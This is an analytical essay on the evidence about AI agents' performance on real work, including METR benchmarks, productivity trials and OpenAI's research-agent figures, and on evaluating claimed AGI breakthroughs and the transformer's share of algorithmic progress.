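METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of the differences. A program can score every task, agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Software is a large part of office work and models have plainly become better at it, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. But the list describes much of what makes a job hard, and METR has found that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole.

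The November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving at them.

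### Experienced programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 to find out whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

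Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They spent less time writing code, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. The developers knew these projects extremely well, and AI without that knowledge helps least in such cases, so the result doesn't carry over to a beginner or to a new project.

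In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, and it published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The trial had also become hard to run because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and many who did take part held back tasks for the same reason. If AI would have helped most on those tasks, the results understate its benefit. METR judged that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it called its data weak evidence of how much and began redesigning the study.

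Skilled people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower, so surveys in which staff report large gains need independent evidence to support them.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests whether AI can do a whole job rather than help a person do it. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animation, architecture, data analysis and game development. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The score is the percentage of projects that meet this standard.

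At release, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%, or nine projects. Agents handed in corrupted files, left out parts of the job, or produced work that looked amateurish. Companies have since replaced these models several times, so the scores are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026. They do show that a model can have a long time horizon and still fail at most paid work. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of almost five hours on METR's software tasks, but it failed more than 96% of these projects. Many of the projects were longer, but it probably mattered more that they required visual judgement and several kinds of file, and had to satisfy a client instead of a program.

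A more recent test had a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of the models, including the two named in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Those two have the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch's staff know exactly what they want from their own tasks, so they are good and demanding judges, but one small organisation's work is a narrow sample.

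### Agents doing research

Research matters especially here because an AI that could do AI research unaided might speed up its own improvement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. But the agents managed the programming and failed at the research, as one would expect from METR's results on judgement.

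METR has also compared agents with people by cost. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. By March 2026 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving the current record. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend around $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The best agents were cheaper on small budgets, but people did better beyond about $3,300. The people were continuing a project they had built up over two years.

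The largest body of data comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had stepped in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

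OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

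Some of the improvement since March may not come from better agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If people learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that, the success rate rises even when the model stays the same. Growing trust could also lead people to delegate harder tasks, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is.

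In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, an author and investor, uses these data to estimate 80% horizons on real work. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate is plausible, because a curve of METR's form drawn through OpenAI's published rates, 46% at three hours and 35% at six, crosses 80% at about 17 minutes. Naam finds that horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his estimate for Google.

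Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. A company's own specialist might be up to ten times faster, by the estimate Naam cites, so the same agent would have a shorter horizon if it were measured in specialists' minutes. Even after dividing by ten, the projections are still three or four times too long. Naam's comparison also relies on horizons that were extrapolated from another index, because METR hadn't measured those models directly. His numbers are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how well agents do real work, but much weaker evidence of the exact factor.

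Research ideas still come mostly from people. According to Infobae, the OpenAI researchers who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

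### More code, few more products

If AI systems could do most of a software company's work, we would expect more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

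Both increases could be real. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes only that part 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then takes 77% of the time it used to, so a team can release about 30% more. The other 64% might include deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it and talking to customers. These numbers are invented to fit, and some of the extra code may have been of little use, but whenever AI speeds up only one part of a job, the whole job speeds up by less than that part does.

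A METR study of Anthropic's own research found a similar difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A doubling would still be a very large effect for a tool that mostly assists people.

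### Ability or adoption?

Many people object that AI's modest effect on the economy reflects organisations and law more than AI's limits. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Electric motors are a good precedent. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from them, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine. The law can slow adoption too, as in radiology, where a doctor still takes responsibility for the result.

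The objection is strong against the findings of Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Releases might lag behind coding because AI can't do the remaining work, managers haven't let AI do it, or customers don't want more apps. Neither output data nor surveys of how many firms use AI can distinguish these explanations.

This argument has little force against the Remote Labor Index, Hong's test or the work of Kirgis and colleagues. In each, the agent was allowed to do the whole task and people judged the result, so neither laws nor cautious managers prevented it from producing a good animation or a sound research result. Poor instructions or a badly chosen harness could still have held the agents back, so a low score is a minimum for what the model could do if an expert set it up.

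METR's developer trial falls in between. Access to AI was assigned at random, which removed the usual problem that keen or skilled people adopt it first, so the trial shows how access to the tools affected developers' speed. It can't show how much of the 2025 slowdown came from the model's mistakes and how much from developers who hadn't yet learned to use the model well.

OpenAI's figures are useful because the company has strong reasons to adopt AI, though they don't come from an experiment. Its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest users used far more. Distrust and regulation are therefore unlikely to explain much of the results there. The agents still failed, or needed help, on about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

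## Ideas announced as the route to AGI

The AI agents of 2026 still fail at much paid work, and some researchers think more data and computation won't fix this because current methods lack an essential idea. Several people and companies have announced that they've found such an idea. If any of them is right, there are fewer ideas left to find than those researchers think.

Four questions help in judging such an announcement:

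1. Does the idea make a prediction that could turn out to be false?
2. Has anyone outside the group that proposed it got the same result?
3. Does an ablation show that the new part does the work? An ablation removes or replaces one component, leaves the rest alone and measures how much the result changes.
4. Does the idea beat ordinary methods that use the same amount of computation?

The question about ablations matters because a new system usually differs from older ones in many ways, and its inventors naturally credit the most interesting difference. The question about computation matters because most methods improve with more computation, so a new method may outperform older ones only because its inventors used more.

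### AIXI, a definition of the best possible agent

The most precise theory of general intelligence is about 25 years old. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Marcus Hutter described an agent, now called AIXI, and argued that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can without knowing the rules of its world, assuming only that some computer program could produce them.

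Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its decision rule in a form like this:

action at step *t* = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The terms are easiest to read from the right:

- Σ(q) adds up all the programs *q* that, given the agent's actions, would produce exactly the right observations (*o*) and rewards (*r*). These are the real ones so far, followed by one imagined future.
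- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program that is ℓ(q) bits long. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.
- rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ is the total reward from now until *m* steps ahead.
- Each Σ(or) adds up the possible responses of the world, and each "max" assumes that the agent will choose the best action at that point, using what it has learned by then.
- "arg max" picks the first action on the path with the highest expected total.

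Suppose the agent plans one step ahead and only two programs fit everything it has seen. One is 10 bits long and predicts that pressing a button will bring a reward of 1. The other is 12 bits long and predicts 0. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the expected reward is 0.8, and the agent presses the button unless another action has a higher expected reward. If the reward is 0, the shorter program no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum. An agent that plans further ahead may press a button just to find out which program is right, so AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore.

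No computer, however fast, can run this rule. A program that has produced nothing after a billion steps might give the right output on the next step, or it might run forever. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces the problem to the lack of any general way to tell whether a program will stop. A computer can keep finding programs that fit and adding their weights, but there is no way to know how much of the sum is still missing.

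An endless calculation is often still useful because its answers eventually stop changing. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI's answers may never do so. When two actions are exactly equal in value, the estimates can keep changing which one ranks higher, and no procedure can always recognise a tie. They also showed that the answers do stop changing for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, although nobody can tell when that has happened.

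Hutter had proposed a version that could be run in principle. It considers only programs up to a chosen length *l* and gives each a fixed time *t* per decision. There are about 2ˡ such programs, so each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps. If *l* is 1,000 bits, about the size of one typed sentence, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs to try.

The claim that AIXI is the best agent also depends on the choice of programming language, which the theory leaves open. The language determines how long each program is, and so how much weight it gets. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter built a language in which AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary routine will bring zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to the routine, as long as it brings enough reward, and never learns that this is false. They concluded that the measure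 of intelligence based on AIXI is "entirely subjective". Such languages are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one.

### What the approximation learned

Veness and colleagues made the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. They replaced the sum over all programs with a method that predicts the next few bits of experience from at most the 96 before them and favours simple patterns. Their agent also samples hundreds or thousands of imagined futures instead of examining every one, and spends more effort on the promising ones. In one of their games, the agent has four moves and can make 16 different observations, so examining every future eight steps ahead would mean considering over 280 trillion sequences.

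They tested it on nine games without telling it the rules. These included a maze of four squares, a larger maze with cheese in it, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and poker with three cards. In another game, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other, and the agent can listen for the tiger but hears correctly only 85% of the time. On the eight smaller games, it came close to the best possible play. It needed 2,500 steps of experience for the cheese maze and 5 million for poker.

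The largest game was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, the smell of food, and ghosts or food in a direct line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it never learned to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The agent did at least as well as two earlier learning methods on the smaller games, although the comparison didn't equalise computing time. Veness and colleagues also tested the planning method by replacing it with a much simpler one that used the same number of imagined futures. On six of the eight games, the results barely changed. In a harder version of the tiger game, where the agent had to listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. So the planner mattered when the agent had to carry out several actions in the right order, which most of the games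 didn't require.

These were real results, but the simplifications that made the agent practical also made it less general than AIXI. It could learn only patterns that show up in a short stretch of recent bits, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. It also had to explore by making random moves, because it couldn't plan far enough ahead to calculate the benefits of exploring. Both of its main components came from earlier work on prediction and game playing, so its success is only weak evidence for the theory that inspired their combination.

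### A precise goal and an unknown distance

Hutter himself called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hutter and Shane Legg, compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. Thermodynamics does set a limit on an engine's efficiency, and people can measure how close a real engine comes to it. No one can measure a language model against AIXI this way, because nobody can calculate AIXI's score.

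Genewein and colleagues cautiously link AIXI to current systems. A model trained to predict enormous amounts of text can be seen as a limited version of AIXI's predictor, and adding planning would bring it closer to the whole agent. They think this gives some reason to expect that current methods could make substantial progress, but say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They also say that AIXI's theory isn't the main source of modern progress in AI.

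Even if the link is sound, it provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive. It applies as well to the weak language models of 2019 as to GPT-6 Astra, so we can't use it to tell which of them is close to AGI. AIXI would also be just as good a definition if AGI were a century away.

### VERSES and its open letter

On 19 December 2023, VERSES AI ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* cited a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. VERSES said that it qualified. It also announced that it had made a breakthrough, and quoted Sam Altman, who had told an audience in Cambridge the previous month that "we need another breakthrough".

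The breakthrough was in active inference, which VERSES's chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, developed. An active inference agent keeps a model of the probable causes of what it senses and chooses actions that should make its observations less surprising or teach it something. The calculations quickly become too slow as the model grows. VERSES said it had dealt with this, and that its agents matched and often surpassed the best deep learning with "orders of magnitude less input data".

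That claim is testable, since anyone with both systems could train them on the same data and compare them. But VERSES named no task and gave no score in the letter, and outsiders can't replicate an "internal breakthrough". VERSES also wrote that it was in the early stages of development, which is hard to reconcile with being close to AGI.

VERSES has since published results that people can examine. In December 2024 it reported that its software had beaten OpenAI's o1-preview at Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The win is weak evidence, because the computer scientist Donald Knuth showed in 1977 that a simple procedure always cracks the standard game in five guesses or fewer. In 2025 VERSES researchers published a system called AXIOM, which learned simple arcade-style games within 10,000 steps, faster than standard deep learning methods in their tests. They designed the games themselves and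 built assumptions about moving and colliding objects into the system, but they described the method in full, so others can test it. AXIOM supports the claim about learning from little data, at least in small games, but adds no support for the claim about AGI.

### The Q* reports

VERSES's letter appeared four weeks after news of a secret project at OpenAI. In Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), two unnamed sources said that several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery before the board dismissed Altman that November. One source said that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star", might be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. Given vast computing resources, the source said, it could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students.

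Reuters hadn't seen the letter and couldn't verify what Q* could do. The Decoder noted that a source had told The Verge the board never received such a letter. OpenAI declined to comment, but one of the sources said the company had acknowledged the project in a message to its staff.

Outsiders could conclude almost nothing from the reports. The one ability they described was unimpressive, since GPT-4 had scored 92% on a standard test of grade-school mathematics that March. The researchers' optimism must have come from how Q* solved the problems, or from how its results improved with more computation, and the reports covered neither in any detail.

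Q* may nevertheless have been important. In July 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and was using it to improve its models' reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. The original story about Q* is consistent with a link to o1, because it mentioned a team at OpenAI that was trying to improve how existing models reasoned. The evidence for the link comes largely from unnamed sources, and no outsider can say how much of the 2023 work ended up in o1.

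If the connection is real, the people excited about Q* had seen an early form of what Khoja and Hiscott count as a standard breakthrough. They would then have been right that the method mattered, but not necessarily right about AGI.

### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model

In December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo company founded by two former Google researchers, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". Its press release sets three conditions for AGI. A system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar areas without existing datasets or human help, do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and use no more energy than a person would to learn the same skill.

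The energy condition is easy to test. A person's body uses roughly 100 watts, so 20 hours of practice takes about two kilowatt-hours. A meter on the robot and its computers would show whether they used more. Integral AI published no such measurement in its release. The company said robots had learned new skills without supervision, but didn't name the skills, give a success rate or mention any outside test.

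The conditions also don't require breadth. A robot that safely and efficiently taught itself to fold towels and stack boxes might meet all three, though few people would call it AGI. "AGI-capable" is an even weaker claim, because it describes what the model might become.

After interviewing Jad Tarifi, Integral AI's chief executive, Nikola Danaylov described the company's announcement in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* as "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived", or at least its foundation. A good interview can show that someone has thought carefully about a problem, but it can't replace a measurement. The announcement should hardly change anyone's estimate of how far away AGI is, because a company could have written it just as easily without a working system.

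### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Their model, HRM, has two linked parts, inspired by the way the brain works on several timescales. One updates slowly and is supposed to plan, while the other works quickly on details. HRM has only 27 million parameters, far fewer than the large language models it competed with, and they trained it on about 1,000 examples for each kind of puzzle. It solved hard Sudokus and mazes, and scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's grid-puzzle tests. Wang and colleagues presented HRM as a step towards "a foundational framework capable of Turing-complete universal computation". Posts about the model drew more than 4 million views.

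Unlike VERSES in its letter, Wang and colleagues had released enough for outsiders to test their model. ARC Prize tested it within ten weeks and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. The 32% was still impressive for such a small model, and the drop from 41% doesn't prove that anything was wrong with the original figure, because the hidden puzzles are a different set.

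ARC Prize then ran ablations. Replacing the two-part design with an ordinary transformer of about the same size made very little difference, so the brain-inspired hierarchy wasn't the source of the score. Most of the benefit came from an "outer loop" that Wang and colleagues had hardly discussed. In this loop, the model takes its own answer back as input and improves it several times. The loop mattered most during training, when the model learned to refine its answers.

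HRM was trained on hundreds of altered versions of the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle. Most of its score came from learning those particular puzzles rather than from training on other puzzles, so the score is poor evidence of a general ability to reason.

Later work supports this account. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, drops the hierarchy and applies one small network repeatedly. It has about 7 million parameters, a quarter as many as HRM, and scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its paper won ARC Prize's award for the best paper of 2025. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes HRM's gains mostly to repeated computation.

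Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that much of the simpler model's score came from running it on many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that another prize-winning entry, CompressARC, reached 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 76,000 parameters and no training beforehand. Small systems can evidently do fairly well on these puzzles in several ways, so a good score is weak evidence for any one theory of how the brain reasons.

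### How the transformer was first presented

The most important idea behind today's systems was introduced with much smaller claims. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, mainly as a better way to translate. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches ones written by people, was 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, about two points above the previous best. They also tried it on analysing the grammar of English sentences and said they planned to apply it to images, audio and video, but they made no claim about AGI.

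The paper does well on all four questions. The translation claim could have failed on a public test, and other groups soon built transformers. Vaswani and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and showed, for example, that using a single attention mechanism instead of several in parallel lowered the translation score by almost a point. They also published estimates of the computation used. An earlier Google system scored 24.6 with about as much computation as the larger transformer, while a smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a seventh as much.

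Someone who had checked all this in 2017 would have known that the transformer was a very good translation method, but not that it would become the basis of general-purpose AI. A month earlier, Facebook researchers had also announced record translation scores, with a fast network of a different design that didn't go on to transform the field. The four questions can show that an idea works on the tasks people have tried, but not how far it will go.

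The missing evidence came from making the models much larger. A transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, so it makes good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. The leading older designs processed words one after another. In 2017 the main benefit was shorter training, and the larger translation model took three and a half days on eight chips. OpenAI used the design for a pretrained language model in 2018, and in 2020 it trained GPT-3 with roughly 14,000 times the computation of the larger translation model. GPT-3 could attempt a new task when given a few examples in its instructions. Nobody had shown this in 2017 because nobody had trained a transformer near that size.

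Many ideas work less well when scaled up, or improve too slowly to be worth the cost. Nobody could tell from theory alone whether the transformer was one of them, so someone had to pay to scale it up and find out.

### The cost of dismissing every bold claim

Most announcements of a route to AGI come to little, but a person who dismisses them all will miss any important ideas among them. If two in every hundred contained an important idea, that person would be right 98% of the time and still miss both.

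A quick first check works better. Suppose we consider only announcements with a result outsiders can test, and that both of the important ideas and eight of the others pass. That leaves ten to examine closely, and one in five is worth the effort. These numbers are invented, but the HRM case shows how this can work in practice. ARC Prize found that the advertised idea contributed little and that a neglected one, the refinement loop, contributed a lot. Anyone who had dismissed the paper for its talk of universal computation would have missed that idea.

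The check can also screen out good ideas, because companies keep some of their best ones secret. It would have screened out Q* in 2023, when outsiders had nothing to test. The sensible response then was to leave the question open and decide what evidence would settle it, such as a released model that did much better on new mathematics problems when given more time on each problem. OpenAI released such a model less than a year later.

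## How much past progress came from single breakthroughs

The transformer is the usual example of an idea that changed AI. But since 2012 researchers have also made many smaller improvements to language models, and companies have spent vastly more on computation. How much of the progress came from the transformer matters to anyone who hopes that one more idea of that size would lead to AGI. Researchers have estimated the transformer's share in two studies, with very different results.

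### Measuring an idea in computation

A compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much computation an old method would need to match a new method's result. If the old method takes ten days to train a model to some standard, and the new one takes two days on the same chips, the gain is 5.

For language models the standard is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text it hasn't seen. The loss has a floor above zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The part above that floor is called the reducible loss.

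Researchers can estimate a gain from published results or from their own experiments. Published results cover large models that no university could afford to retrain, but those models differ from one another in many ways at once. Experiments can change one thing at a time, but usually only in small models.

Gains multiply, so the studies compare them on a logarithmic scale, where two tenfold gains each count for half of the hundredfold gain they make together.

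### The estimate from published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted formulas of this kind:

loss = (A ÷ Nᵅ) × e^(−*at*) + (B ÷ Dᵝ) × e^(−*bt*)

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and *t* is the publication date in years. The other letters are fitted constants. The two terms with *t* represent better methods, because they lower the loss each year even if nobody uses a larger model or more text.

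"Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. The paper warns that no pair of models in its data showed a gain that large.

To isolate the transformer, they let the formula multiply the loss by an extra factor for the 103 transformers in the data. This factor lowered the reducible loss by 4.6%. That sounds tiny, but loss falls so slowly as computation grows that an older design would need about 7.2 times the computation to make up the difference. The transformer's share of the algorithmic gains is then:

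log 7 ÷ log 20,000 ≈ 20%

A fifth of nine years is nearly two years of progress. The confidence interval for the 7.2 estimate runs from 3.3 to 45.7, so the share could be from 12% to 39%.

All of this leaves out the growth in computation, which increased about a million-fold over the same period. If we include it, the transformer accounts for only about 8% of the combined improvement. But this probably understates the transformer's contribution, as Ho and colleagues point out, because the transformer may have made it easier to use so much computation effectively.

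### Experiments on small models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained their own models instead. They began with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one. Most components mattered little. A newer method of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44, and a newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output, gave 1.17. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range.

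Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the transformer design itself, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain. When the researchers compared a complete modern transformer with a complete older network, the actual gain was 7.9-fold. Ablations can exaggerate the benefit of a new component because the older one it is compared with may not suit the rest of a modern system. As an analogy, the researchers suggest that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

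A gain of 7.9 is far short of 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for improvements that become more valuable as computation grows.

They compared transformers with the leading earlier design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. They trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs, and found that each followed a simple rule:

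reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

C is the computation used for training. The exponent α, which sets how fast the loss falls as C grows, was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times the computation therefore cuts reducible loss by 19% for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

A transformer needs about 1,700 times the computation to halve its reducible loss, while an LSTM needs about 31,000 times. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM therefore grows roughly 18-fold with each halving. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower one. Extending the lines to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

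These measurements don't show why the transformer improves faster. One plausible reason is that it can use any earlier word directly, while the LSTM has to compress all the earlier text into its summary, so extra capacity helps the transformer more. The training passages were only 128 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the advantage could be larger on long documents.

The smaller improvements, by contrast, were worth about the same at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested. When they put four older components back into the transformer, α hardly changed, at 0.089.

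### Where the 3,360-fold gain came from

Another change that became more valuable with scale was a better way to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the budget make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who built a model called Chinchilla, found that the model and the training text should grow about equally, each to around 3.2 times its previous size.

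Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since LSTMs.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
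| **Total** | **about 3,360** | **3.53** | **100%** |

The gains multiply to the total, apart from rounding, so their logarithms add up to the total's logarithm, 3.53. The two largest changes together account for 3.12 of that, or 88%.

The 3.7 comes from formulas, not from training runs. It assumes that companies had been following the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they had. Ho and colleagues separately calculated a gain of 2 to 4 for the same change, so the number is plausible. Calling this change a breakthrough is odd, though, because it mostly corrected a mistake.

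### Why the two studies disagree

Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with 20% of the algorithmic gains, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with 72%. Much of the difference comes from the assumption in Ho's formula that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size. Under this assumption, the gain barely depends on scale, rising from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵.

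If the transformer's real advantage grows with computation, part of that advantage has to appear in other terms of the fit, most likely the yearly ones, because transformers were getting larger every year. The growing benefit of one idea from 2017 would then look like a steady supply of new ideas.

One finding by Ho and colleagues fits this explanation. Algorithmic progress didn't clearly slow down after 2018, which they took as a reason to doubt that one pivotal invention had been followed by lesser advances. But computing budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year, so an advantage that increases with computation could have kept measured progress going even if nobody had invented anything else.

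The choice of comparison matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which each word passes through only part of the network. The gain grows by about 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when they are compared with ordinary transformers. The yearly rate at which algorithms improve is therefore a poor guide to how often people have new ideas.

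Gundlach and colleagues quote Ho's estimate for the transformer as 60, but the March 2024 version of Ho's paper gives 7.2. That paper also cites a gain of 61 from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 translation system. Some of that gain may come from other improvements in the three years between them.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest models in Gundlach's experiments used very roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for 2023 come from extending the lines to budgets about 100,000 times larger. Small errors in the slopes greatly affect the result over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the gap between the two values of α 25% smaller or larger. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860 if the lines still had to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, and from 17 to 2.16 million if they didn't.

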